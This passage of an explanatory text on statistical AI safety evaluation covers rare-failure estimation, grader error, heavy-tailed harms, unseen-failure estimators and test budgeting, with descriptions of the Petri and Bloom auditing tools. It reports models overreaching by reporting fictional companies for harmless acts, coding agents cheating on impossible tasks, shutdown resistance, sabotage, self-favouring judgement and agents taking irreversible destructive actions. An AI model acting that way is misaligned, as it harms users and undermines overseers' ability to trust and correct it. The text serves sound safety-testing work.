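Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B look equally safe in the first column, and Phi-4 looks only slightly safer. But when the models are asked repeatedly, the gap between Llama and Phi-4 is 47 percentage points.

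An evaluator who can't run 10,000 tries per prompt can extrapolate from a few. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) fits a Beta distribution to each prompt's probability of producing a failure on a single try, across a set of prompts. In one of its simulations, the distribution has parameters 0.4 and 4, so about 9% of prompts would produce a failure on a single try, but 89% would produce at least one in 1,000 tries. The forecast depends on the shape of the fitted distribution near zero, where a few tries per prompt provide the least information, and it applies only to prompts from the same source.

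### Importance sampling

Angell and colleagues use a different method to avoid the 10,000 tries. In importance sampling, the evaluator draws replies from a version of the model altered to fail more often, then gives each reply a weight that corrects for the alteration. The estimate from k replies is

estimated elicitation probability = (1/k) Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

where h(x) is 1 if reply x is a failure and 0 if it isn't, p(x) is the probability that the original model would give that reply, and q(x) is the probability that the altered version would. The correction for adaptive testing uses the same kind of weights.

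Suppose the original model fails on a prompt once in 10,000 tries and the altered version fails 20% of the time. In 500 runs, the altered version produces about 100 failures. If each of those replies is 2,000 times as likely from the altered version as from the original, each gets a weight of 1/2,000. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, which is the original model's failure rate. In 500 runs of the original model, the evaluator would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

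With equal weights like these, direct sampling would need about 2,500 times as many runs for the same precision. Real replies have very unequal weights, because the altered version makes some failures much more likely than others, so the saving is smaller. Angell and colleagues found a saving of 10 to 20 times, which still let them estimate rates near one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

The worst case is a failure that the altered version rarely produces. Suppose half of the original model's failures are of a kind that the altered version produces only once in 10,000 runs. The estimate will still be right on average, but with 500 runs, the evaluator will miss this kind 95% of the time and get about half the true failure rate. In the other 5% of cases, a single reply with a weight of 0.5 will make the estimate about ten times too high.

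A model altered too strongly fails often, but in ways that the original rarely would. Angell and colleagues therefore test many altered versions on a tenth of the prompts and keep the one that should give the most stable estimates. They also blend in the original model, so that the altered version can still produce every reply the original can.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with their own method on three harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. With 1,024 samples, the importance-sampling estimates were 31% too low, 44% too low and 129% too high. But on two of the three requests, the altered version failed less often than the original. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how much importance sampling depends on finding a good altered version than of how well it works with one.

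Liu and colleagues do not alter the model. Their method starts many replies at once and pauses them at intervals to see which look likely to end in a failure. Suppose 100 unfinished replies each have a weight of 0.01, and two look dangerous. The method replaces those two with 50 copies that share their combined weight of 0.02, or 0.0004 each, and keeps 50 of the other 98 replies, which share the remaining 0.98. The original model then continues every reply independently. If five of the 50 copies end in a failure, they add 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%, to the estimate. A poor guess about which replies look dangerous makes the estimate noisier, but it is still right on average. On the same three requests, the errors were 14% to 26%.

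*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates much lower rates in very small models. It covers how often models with one to four layers would choose a particular next word, at rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The method divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If an event has nine stages, and each has a one-in-ten chance once the previous stage has happened, an evaluator can measure each stage separately and multiply the nine probabilities to get one in a billion.

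Parulekar and Liu also found that the best method depended on which errors are worse. Methods that search for triggering inputs often found none and so estimated zero. A method that tended to overestimate scored best when underestimates were penalised heavily, while their own method usually scored best when both errors counted equally. An evaluator looking for a reason to hold back a release could reasonably prefer the method that overestimates.

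These methods all require access to the model's internal activity or its word probabilities. Developers have this access, but outside evaluators of a closed model usually don't. The tests also used short replies from fairly small models. Angell and colleagues explain how importance sampling could work for conversations and for models that reason before answering, but they haven't tested this. Agents would be harder still, because the weight for a long task is the product of the weights for its steps, and these products vary much more than the individual weights.

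### When the prompts miss the real tail

A forecast from test prompts assumes that future prompts will come from the same source. Jones and colleagues drew both sets from one pool, so their error figures don't include errors caused by changes in how people use the model. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model.

Small changes in wording can greatly change how often a model fails. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request, they estimated that Llama 3.1 8B would fail about once in eight million tries with the original wording and 28% of the time with the worst of the 25 rewordings. The lower figure is very uncertain because no direct test could check it, but with a difference this large, a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to how often the model would fail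 on the same request worded differently.

Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rewordings to forecast the worst cases among the other 70%. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was easy because the researchers had split the rewordings at random. Nearly every request in the 70% therefore also appeared in the 30% with different wording.

The sample must also be large enough to reach the true tail. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that the method of Jones and colleagues may badly underestimate the risk when one kind of task is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in use. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 belongs to a kind that causes a failure 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of including none of them, in which case the line will be fitted only to the other prompts. In the earlier example, it would still predict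 that the highest failure probability among 100,000 prompts is 28%, when about ten of them would have a failure probability of 90%.

The line may not stay straight. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* lists several common distributions whose tails don't follow it, and in one of the paper's tests on natural prompts, the highest scores were above the fitted line. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts and describe this as only slightly more extrapolation on the graph, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, twice the longest range they tested. Butler and Finelli's objection applies here, because the experiment that would show whether the line is still straight is too expensive to run.

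Finally, evaluators can only measure the elicitation probability of a behaviour they have defined, so none of these methods can forecast a failure that nobody has thought of. Reusing old samples after broadening a definition can also make an estimate inaccurate. In another test, Liu and colleagues estimated how often a small model wrote toxic stories, then lowered the threshold for calling a story toxic, which raised the true rate from about 4 to 29 in 100,000. When they reused the samples from the altered model, the new estimate was 58% too low, because that model's output was concentrated on stories that met the old definition.

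### Grader errors at low failure rates

Every estimate in this section that relies on a grader assumes that its mistakes are much rarer than the failures it looks for. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how this assumption fails at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of what users see. If the true rate is θ, the grader catches a share r of real failures, and it wrongly flags a share f of harmless replies, then

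measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Suppose a model fails in 0.01% of runs, and the grader catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies. In 100,000 runs there are about ten real failures, and the grader flags nine of them along with about 100 harmless replies. The measured rate is 0.109%, about eleven times the true rate. If the model never failed, the grader would still flag about 100 replies, and chance could easily make that 109. The result is almost no evidence that the model ever fails.

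*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that an imperfect grader overstates low rates and understates high ones. The grader in this example overstates rates below about 1% and understates rates above that. An evaluator could use it to measure flattery without much trouble, but not to measure file deletion.

If the evaluator knows r and f, the true rate is easy to recover:

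θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

It is hard to estimate f precisely enough. Estimating a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points takes about 380,000 harmless replies with reliable labels, and even that margin is as large as the failure rate in the example. Having people check the 109 flagged replies takes far less work. They would identify the nine real failures among them and miss only the one that the grader didn't flag.

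Importance sampling doesn't remove the problem, because the weights correct for the altered model but not for the grader's mistakes. In the example with 500 runs, about 400 replies were harmless, with an average weight of 1.25. If the grader wrongly flagged one of them, the estimated failure rate would rise from 0.01% to 0.26%. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this would happen about a third of the time. Such a reply is easy to find because its weight is 2,500 times that of a typical real failure, so evaluators should check the flagged replies with the largest weights by hand.

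False alarms could also explain some of the failures that Angell and colleagues found in 10,000 tries at each request. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to fail at least once, even for a perfectly safe model. Only 17.9% of requests appeared to fail on Olmo 3 7B, so if the grader's mistakes were spread evenly, it wrongly flagged at most about one reply in 50,000. At that rate, most of the apparent failures on Llama 3.1 8B, which affected 74% of requests, would be real, although the grader may have made more mistakes on Llama's replies.

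A grader can also miss most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language model that checked the work of agents handling transactions, and found that the model caught about a fifth of the known defect patterns. On one set of conversations it reported no defects. If a grader catches a fifth of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate from runs with no reported failures is five times as high. Such runs don't establish any upper bound unless someone has measured what share of failures the grader catches.

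## When a few failures carry most of the harm

Even an exact failure rate measures only how often a model fails. Expected harm also depends on how severe the failures are, and average severity can be a poor guide. For example, an agent might wrongly delete a temporary folder a hundred times and a hospital's patient records once. The measured average would then depend almost entirely on whether the sample included the patient records case.

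### Rare failures and heavy tails

A harm distribution is heavy-tailed if rare, extreme cases account for most of the total harm. *Tail Events and Black Swans*, part of an online textbook on AI safety, illustrates this by comparing shark attacks with forest fires. A shark can't usually attack many people at once, so even the deadliest attacks account for a small share of all victims. Fire spreads from tree to tree, so a few huge fires may destroy more forest than all the others together. Shark attacks are therefore rare but not heavy-tailed. An AI failure can also be both common and heavy-tailed. For example, an agent might often delete the wrong files, with most of the harm coming from the few times those files are important.

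The standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. If m is the smallest severity, the share of failures with a severity above x is

(x/m)^(−a)

The number a is the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. The usual comparison is an exponential distribution with mean severity μ, in which the share above x is e^(−x/μ).

The worst of n failures will typically be near the severity that one failure in n exceeds. Setting each share equal to 1/n gives

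Pareto: worst ≈ m × n^(1/a)

exponential: worst ≈ μ × ln n

With a power-law tail and a = 1.5, ten times as many failures make the worst case about 4.6 times as severe (10^(1/1.5)). With an exponential tail, they add only about 2.3 times the mean severity (ln 10 times the mean) to the worst case. Both distributions in the table have a mean of 3.

| Failures seen | Typical worst case, exponential | Typical worst case, Pareto with a = 1.5 |
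|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 14 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 21 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 28 | 464 |

After ten failures, the exponential behaviour looks slightly more dangerous, so an evaluator with a small sample could easily conclude that the Pareto behaviour is safer.

A heavy tail also makes the average severity hard to measure. At a = 1.5, halving the typical error in the average takes about eight times as many failures, compared with four times for an exponential tail. At a = 1.1, the worst 1% of failures cause 66% of the harm, and a sample of 50 failures has a 60% chance of including none of them.

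### Why counting failures misleads

Evaluators often judge a search by how many new kinds of failure it finds. Suppose severity follows the Pareto distribution in the table, and each tenfold increase in the number of failures adds ten new kinds, much like the pattern Böhme and Falk found in fuzzing. Between the 10th failure and the 100th, the search finds new kinds at a rate of 11 per 100 failures. Between the 100th and the 1,000th, that rate drops to about one per 100, but the severity of the worst failure found so far rises from 22 to 100.

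A team that plotted only the number of kinds would see the curve flatten and might stop testing. If it also plotted the worst severity so far, it would see that this curve had not levelled off. The example with twelve situations had a similar problem, because the last suite added only a few situations, but they accounted for most of the harm.

Counting failures can also mislead a company about whether a new version is safer. If the new version fails a fifth as often but each failure does ten times as much harm on average, total harm doubles.

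### Evidence from AI incidents

There is little direct evidence that AI harms are heavy-tailed. Showing this would require a large set of incidents with each loss measured in dollars, deaths or some other unit, but public databases mostly contain ratings instead.

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates each one from 0 to 5 on ten types of harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and only ten have a rating of 5. The ratings rank incidents by severity but don't measure how much the loss grows with each step, so they can't show whether the ten incidents rated 5 caused more harm in total than the 1,166 rated 1. If each step doubles the loss, the ten caused about a seventh as much harm as the 1,166, but if each step multiplies it by ten, they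 caused 86 times as much.

Giudici and colleagues also calculate a "concentration" score for each type of harm, which measures how unevenly incidents fall across the rating levels. A high score isn't evidence of heavy tails, because a type of harm can score high when nearly all its incidents have low ratings. Environmental harm had the highest score, although its direct ratings were mostly low. The researchers warn that a high score doesn't mean greater severity.

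Another weakness of the ratings is that a language model assigns them from incident reports (Mylius, 2025, *Scalable AI Incident Classification*). The reports come from the AI Incident Database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that this database includes alleged near harms as well as actual ones, and that AI harms are generally underreported. If small harms go unreported more often than large ones, the tail will look heavier than it is.

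*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurers and researchers, estimates that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew about 4.5-fold a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Over a similar period, the worst cases seemed to become more severe. In 2022 the well-known case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google over false claims in AI search results that allegedly cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars, and families had filed wrongful death suits against AI companies.

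The worst case can get worse simply because there are more incidents, even if the tail isn't getting heavier. With four times as many incidents and an unchanged Pareto tail of index 1.5, the worst one would typically be 2.5 times as bad. The rise that Trout and colleagues describe is far larger, but it is based on a handful of prominent cases, some still in court. They say only that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if little is done about extreme risks.

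Some forecasts assume a heavy tail. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) gives the example of an AI-driven robot that takes over picking goods in a warehouse. The model starts from data on ordinary machinery, then adds a small probability of an extreme failure drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. Experts can choose both that probability and how heavy the tail is. This is a sensible way to explore possible outcomes, but the heavy tail in the results comes from the experts' choice.

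### Evidence from other disasters

The case for heavy-tailed AI harms therefore rests mainly on analogy. Cyber losses are the closest comparison, because an AI agent with access to a company's computers can cause many of the same losses as an intruder. Maillart and Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found a tail index of about 0.7 for the number of people whose personal data was lost in each event. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) reports an estimate equivalent to about 1.0 for the damage from cyber incidents, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 1.8. These estimates are uncertain, but most of the interval is below 1.5, so the tails may well be heavier than the one in the table.

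Even cyber risk, an older field, has little usable data. In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021) started with more than 132,000 recorded cyber events, but only 3,792 had both a loss figure and the company details needed for the analysis.

Nuclear power is a more distant analogy, but it shows that the worst accidents can become more damaging even as accidents become rarer and the typical one does less damage. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) collected 174 accidents and estimated the damage from each in dollars. The number of accidents per reactor fell substantially from the 1970s. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the median damage also fell, to less than a third of its earlier level, but the tail of the damage distribution became much heavier, with an index of about 0.55. The Fukushima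 disaster of 2011 alone accounts for nearly 60% of the total damage from all 174 accidents.

Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge that better reporting of small accidents may explain part of the change. They also cite a pattern in other complex systems, where better controls prevent small failures but sometimes allow larger ones. The AI trends that Trout and colleagues describe look similar but cover only a few years.

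Researchers tend to study tails in fields already known for disasters, which weakens all of these analogies. The analogies are still a good reason to take heavy tails seriously for agents that control computer systems, where one mistake can spread. But they don't justify assuming a heavy tail for every AI behaviour, since some, such as overpraising a poem, are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

### Three ways to check for a heavy tail

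Evaluators can look for heavy tails in their own results if they record how much harm each failure would have done. Suppose they have found five failures with severities above 10: 400, 90, 40, 20 and 12.

One check is a log-log survival plot, which shows, for each severity, the share of failures at least that severe, on logarithmic axes. A Pareto tail gives a straight line with a slope of −a, because the logarithm of (x/m)^(−a) is −a × ln x plus a constant. An exponential tail bends downwards.

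However, a line that looks straight is weak evidence of a power law, because some other distributions, such as the log-normal, can also look straight over part of their range (*Probability Distributions in Complex Systems*, 2007). In one experiment from *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2012), a statistical test could rule out a power law for log-normal data only when the sample had more than about 300 values, and few evaluators will ever have that many severe failures of one behaviour.

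The evaluator should also avoid fitting a line to a histogram. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, generated 10,000 values from a power law with an index of 1.5. Lines fitted to histograms gave an index of 0.39 or 0.19, depending on bar width. Lines fitted to the survival plot gave 1.48 or 1.49.

A simpler check is the share of total harm due to the largest case. In the example, it is 400 out of 562, or 71%. With an index below 1, this share stays large however many failures the evaluator collects, and Wheatley and colleagues give 1 − a as a rough guide to its size. With an exponential tail, it shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. But the largest of five exponential severities would account for 46% of the total on average, and for 71% or more about 3% of the time. A large share is therefore much stronger evidence of a heavy tail in a sample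 of 500 than in a sample of five. A small share isn't reassuring, because the worst case may not have happened yet.

The Hill estimator gives a figure for the index itself. For k severities above a threshold u, it is

a ≈ k / Σ ln(x/u)

With a threshold of 10, the five ratios are 40, 9, 4, 2 and 1.2. Their logarithms are 3.69, 2.20, 1.39, 0.69 and 0.18, which add up to 8.15, so the index is 5/8.15, or about 0.6. The standard error is roughly a/√k, which is 0.6/√5, or nearly 0.3. Two standard errors either way give a range from about 0.1 to 1.2.

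That range matters because a Pareto distribution with an index of 1 or less has an infinite mean. Real harms have a ceiling, since an agent can't delete more data than exists, so their mean is finite but depends heavily on that ceiling. With an index of 0.6 and a minimum severity of 10, a ceiling of 1,000 gives a mean of about 140, while a ceiling of a million gives about 2,500. For a behaviour like this, finding out how much an agent could destroy may be more useful than measuring its failure rate more precisely.

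Choosing the threshold is the main difficulty with the Hill estimator, according to *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*. A low threshold lets in ordinary failures that don't follow the tail's pattern, while a high one leaves few cases. The width of that paper's interval implies that only about 21 losses were above its threshold. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the index takes about 100 failures above the threshold. The estimator also produces an index even when a Pareto distribution doesn't fit the data.

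### Severity scores with a maximum

None of these checks can work if the severity score has a low maximum. On a scale that stops at 10, severities of 400, 90, 40, 20 and 12 all become 10, so the largest case accounts for 20% of the total, as if all five were equally bad.

The International Nuclear Event Scale, which nuclear regulators use, has the same problem because it stops at 7. Wheatley and colleagues calculate that Fukushima would need a score between 10 and 11 for the scale to match the damage. Scores in the airline experiment stopped at 5, so every irreversible action got the same score, whether it cancelled one booking or a thousand.

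A scale can cover a wider range if each step means ten times as much harm as the one before, but the top step still lumps together everything beyond it. Evaluators should therefore also record the underlying quantities, such as the number of files deleted, the money lost or the hours needed to restore a service. The extreme-value forecasts of elicitation probabilities didn't have this problem, because a probability can't exceed 1.

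### Estimating unseen kinds of failure

Tail checks use only failures that have already appeared. To estimate how much is still unseen, evaluators can use a method that, according to *STADS*, Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. His colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose testers have recorded 200 failures and sorted them into kinds. They have seen 12 kinds exactly once and 6 kinds exactly twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure is a new kind is

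(kinds seen once) / (failures recorded) = 12/200 = 6%

To see why, imagine that a failure picked at random from the 200 was the last to arrive. It would have been a new kind only if none of the other 199 was of the same kind, which is true of 12 of the 200.

The 6% is a share of failures, not runs. If the model fails in 1% of runs, a new kind of failure will appear about once in 1,700 runs. In a product with a million daily uses, that would be 600 times a day.

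Anne Chao's estimator, published in 1984, gives a minimum for the number of unseen kinds:

(kinds seen once)² / (2 × kinds seen twice) = 12² / (2 × 6) = 12

The formula comes from the chances that testers see a given kind zero times, once or twice. If they expect to see it λ times, these chances are about e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. The square of the second equals twice the product of the other two, so if all kinds were equally common, the formula would give the expected number of unseen kinds. When some kinds are much rarer than others, the true number is higher than the formula gives, because very rare kinds add to the unseen total but add little to the counts of kinds seen once or twice.

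If twelve unseen kinds of failure shared the 6% equally, each would account for 0.5% of failures. But the sample can't rule out 1,200 unseen kinds, each accounting for 0.005%.

A related formula, the Good–Toulmin estimator, predicts how many new kinds further testing will find. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) gives it as

t × (kinds seen once) − t² × (kinds seen twice) + t³ × (kinds seen three times) − …

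where t is the number of further failures divided by the number already recorded. For another 100 failures, t is 0.5, and the first two terms give 6 − 1.5, or 4.5 new kinds. The formula works well until the sample has doubled, but beyond that it can become unstable.

### When the estimates fail

Good–Turing and Chao estimates rely on testers drawing failures at random from the conditions that matter. Greedy selection breaks this assumption by picking tests that differ from one another, and adaptive testing breaks it by using earlier results to choose the next tests. Suppose the testers rerun the tests behind the 12 kinds of failure they have seen once, to check that they can reproduce them, and add the repeats to the record. If every failure reappears, no kind has been seen exactly once, and both estimates fall to zero even though the testers have learned nothing about unseen kinds. A search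 designed to find varied failures can make the estimates too high by filling the record with unusual failures that users rarely meet.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) shows how to correct for an adaptive plan, using weights like those that correct failure rates from adaptive tests. The correction has the same limits as those weights, so it doesn't help with strange prompts from a search program.

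The estimates also depend on how finely testers divide failures into kinds. A team that puts every mistake with a tool into one category will soon have no categories seen only once. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show in *Blind-Spot Mass* that merging categories can only make coverage look better. They studied data from wearable sensors that recognise activities such as walking. When they split the activities by sensor tilt and movement intensity, the number of distinct situations rose from 14 to 78, and a larger share of use fell in situations with too little data.

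Even a perfect estimate of the chance of a new kind of failure would not include how severe it is. If known failures have an average severity of 1 and new ones an average of 1,000, the 6% of failures that are new will cause over 98% of the harm. Pal and colleagues define a version of their measure that weights each situation by its risk, but it works only for situations already on a list.

### Warning signs

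Since neither kind of estimate can rule out severe unseen failures, evaluators should also look for signs that their tests are missing them. One sign is a long list of kinds of failure seen only once. Li and colleagues had a language model look for failures in the records of 1,033 real coding-agent sessions with low success scores. Grouping similar failures gave 538 kinds, an average of fewer than two sessions per kind. A finer or coarser grouping would change the number, but failures this scattered suggest that many more kinds remain unseen.

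Irreversible actions are another concern. If an agent sends the wrong draft to a colleague, someone can correct the mistake before it does much damage, but if it wires money to a stranger or erases the only copy of a database, it may be impossible to limit the loss. Evaluators can list the actions that an agent's tools allow and check how many of the irreversible ones their tests have reached.

Shared causes can produce a heavy tail even when each failure does modest harm. Suppose 1,000 companies use agents that each have a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day. If the agents fail independently, about one company a day has a problem. If they all depend on the same model and fail together, nothing happens on most days, but about once every three years all 1,000 fail at once. The average is the same, but only the second case can overwhelm the people who have to repair the damage. Trout and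 colleagues report that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) similarly concludes that better information about individual risks can't correct an insurance premium that leaves out shared shocks. A failure that appears in several products built on one model therefore deserves more attention than a failure confined to one product.

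Near misses are a warning sign too. An agent might try to delete a live database and fail only because it lacked a permission that another customer's agent has. Evaluators should score such attempts by what would have happened if nothing had blocked them.

Severity may also grow with an agent's access. To test this, an evaluator can take an agent that sometimes deletes the wrong records and give it access to 100 records, then 10,000, then a million. A test with only 100 records would not show whether the losses grow. If the agent deletes one record each time, access matters little. If it deletes everything it can reach, the harm will vary as widely as access does among customers, and a few customers with very large databases could suffer most of the total loss.

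### Speculative extremes

A serious objection to giving extreme harms so much attention is that imagined disasters can absorb any budget. Suppose someone proposes a failure with a severity of a billion and a probability of one in a million per use. Its expected harm is 1,000 units per use, compared with a combined 0.02 for the three behaviours in the table of expected harm. Even if the guessed probability is a thousand times too high, the proposed failure still outweighs them 50 to 1. A thousand clean runs would only rule out rates above 0.3%, so testing couldn't settle the matter. Neyman allocation makes the problem worse. If severity has a Pareto tail with an index of 2 or less, its variance is infinite, and the formula would assign that behaviour every run. The evaluator would then neglect failures that are already hurting users.

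Ignoring extremes is also a guess, though, because it treats their probability as zero. Nuclear engineers estimated accident risk by listing scenarios and assigning each a probability. Wheatley and colleagues report that almost all studies of actual accidents have found those estimates far too low. Some specialists reply that the analyses often covered only normal operation or faults inside the plant, but leaving out other causes is part of why the estimates were too low.

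A rare disaster is worth testing for if it depends on a step that tests can measure, because evaluators then don't have to spend thousands of runs waiting for the disaster itself. For example, an evaluator who worries that an agent will destroy a company's data can test how often the agent takes an irreversible action without asking. If it does so in 10 of 200 runs, the company has good reason to restrict the agent's permissions, even if nobody can estimate the chance of total loss. A cheap safeguard, such as a backup that the agent can't reach, may be worth adding without any test, because it limits the worst-case damage however often the agent fails.

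This approach leaves out disasters with no measurable step leading up to them. They may still deserve research into how they could happen, but until that research identifies something to measure, more test runs would reveal little about them.

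## Dividing a budget and deciding when to stop

After ruling out tests that would reveal little, evaluators still have to divide their runs among the rest. They can combine the four ways of choosing, because finding a failure and measuring how often it happens are separate jobs. A sensible order is to search widely for failures first, then use fresh tests to measure the ones found. Anthropic has released a tool for each job.

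### Petri and Bloom

Petri, first released in October 2025, is the tool for searching. A researcher writes a short "seed instruction" that describes a situation, and an auditor model turns it into a long conversation with the model under test. The auditor plays the user, invents tools and their results, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model scores each transcript on qualities such as deception, so people can read the worst ones first.

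In the first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models, and several models tried to report wrongdoing at the fictional companies they worked for. The researchers then changed the scenario one feature at a time. Models reported more often when their instructions gave them more freedom to act, and some reported companies for harmless acts such as putting sugar in candy.

Petri's scores are a poor guide to failure rates. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tested each model on 181 seed instructions with two different auditors. Anthropic treats the scores as meaningful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many instructions could provoke the behaviour. If ten of the 181 gave a model a chance to deceive and it always did, its average deception score would be 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding ten more such instructions would raise the score to 0.105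 without any change in the model.

Bloom is the tool for measuring one behaviour that a researcher has already chosen. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages.

1. **Understanding.** A model studies the researcher's description of the behaviour and any example transcripts.
2. **Ideation.** It writes many different scenarios that might bring the behaviour out.
3. **Rollout.** It plays the user and the tools in each scenario until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its limit.
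4. **Judgment.** A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counts as an occurrence.

Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours: encouraging a user's delusions, carrying out sabotage when instructed, resisting shutdown, and favouring themselves when meant to judge neutrally. They ran three suites of 100 runs per behaviour on each model, or 19,200 runs in all. Repeating the suite shows how much the result depends on which scenarios Bloom writes. If a model never showed a behaviour in its 300 runs, that would rule out only rates above about 1%, and only in scenarios like Bloom's. Any rate measured this way also differs from the rate in ordinary use, because most users don't keep steering a conversation towards one kind of misconduct.

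To check that Bloom measures what it should, the researchers instructed models to show ten odd traits and compared them with unaltered versions, using suites of 50 runs. Bloom distinguished the instructed models from the unaltered ones on nine of the ten traits. The exception was self-promotion, which the unaltered model showed about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom detects strong tendencies, but a model instructed to flatter is an easy case, and the experiment reveals little about how well Bloom detects small differences.

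Anthropic combined the two tools in Petri 3.0 in May 2026 and handed their development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* comes with more than 20 ready-made behaviours, and the evaluator sets the number of scenarios. The test for encouraging emotional attachment uses ten by default. If the behaviour appears in none of the ten runs, its true rate could still be as high as 26%, so an evaluator who wants to measure that rate needs more scenarios.

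### How much the auditor matters

In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested how much Petri's scores change when only the auditor's information changes. They audited coding agents for cheating on impossible tasks, using four pairings of auditor and tested model and running about 20 audits in each condition. Giving the auditor some real software as inspiration cut the average cheating score, on a 1-to-10 scale, from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. Giving it records of the tested model's behaviour on a related benchmark raised the score in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of that rise also appeared when the auditor saw only the abstract of the benchmark's paper.

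Neither kind of material consistently affected flattery or compliance with harmful requests. But the cheating results show that a Petri score does not depend on the tested model alone. This sensitivity is useful to someone who is only looking for failures, because a page of background may make the search much more productive.

Bloom has the same weakness to some degree. When Gupta and colleagues changed the model that plays the user, the gap on one trait between altered and unaltered models fell from about six points to one. An evaluator therefore has to choose the setup before measuring and use it for every model.

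*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) gives a small example of searching and then measuring. An auditor held 20 ten-turn conversations with each of several models. The researchers pooled the 50 prompts per model that had led to the most worrying replies, then ran every model once on the whole pool. Using the same prompts for every model makes the comparison fairer than one between separate searches, but it still favours any model that contributed no prompts, since none were chosen for their effect on that model. Measuring how often worrying replies occur in ordinary use would take fresh prompts, because every prompt in the pool had already led to a worrying reply.

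### An example with 10,000 runs

Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 runs to test 20 behaviours. At the leaderboard price of $1.84 a run, the runs would cost $18,400. One reasonable way to divide the runs is into four parts.

| Part of the budget | Runs | What it insures against |
|---|---|---|
| A floor of 300 runs for each behaviour | 6,000 | A fault in a behaviour that everyone expected to be safe |
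| Extra runs by expected harm | 2,500 | A poor estimate where an error would be costly |
| Adaptive search | 1,000 | Failures that only appear in situations nobody wrote a test for |
| Random audits outside the list | 500 | Behaviours missing from the list |

The floor of 300 runs per behaviour gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if a behaviour fails 1% of the time, but only a 26% chance if it fails 0.1% of the time. If 20 behaviours each failed 1% of the time, about one of them would still show no failures in its 300 runs. To be 95% confident about all the behaviours that showed no failures at once, the evaluator should therefore quote a maximum failure rate of 2%, not 1%. The 300 runs should also use 300 different scenarios, since repeating a few prompts could miss failures that only other prompts trigger.

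The extra runs matter most for severe failures. If half of the 2,500 extra runs are used to test for data deletion, the total for that behaviour rises from 300 to 1,550, and the chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 0.1% of runs rises from 26% to 79%. Sharing the extra runs equally among the behaviours would raise that chance only to 35%. An evaluator can set the shares with Neyman allocation, leaving out any behaviour if no test result would change a decision.

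The adaptive search could use Petri, or Thompson sampling over a set of existing scenarios. The failures it finds need further investigation, and the failure rates observed during the search are biased, so the evaluator should reserve some of the 2,500 runs for after the search and use them to measure how often those failures occur.

For the random audits, the evaluator draws situations from recent real use without looking at the list, and a reader checks each transcript for anything unwanted. If the reader finds nothing new in 500 transcripts, unlisted failures together probably affect less than 0.6% of uses, assuming the reader would have noticed them. If new kinds of failure appear, a Good–Turing estimate roughly indicates how many more to expect.

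These proportions are a judgement about which mistakes are most likely and most serious, not the result of a theorem. A floor of 100 runs per behaviour would free 4,000 runs but raise the ceiling on the failure rate to 3% for a behaviour with no observed failures. A floor of 500 would use the whole budget. The next table shows how the division might change in two other situations.

| Part of the budget | Usual case | Severity well known | New kind of model |
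|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 6,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected harm | 2,500 | 5,500 | 1,500 |
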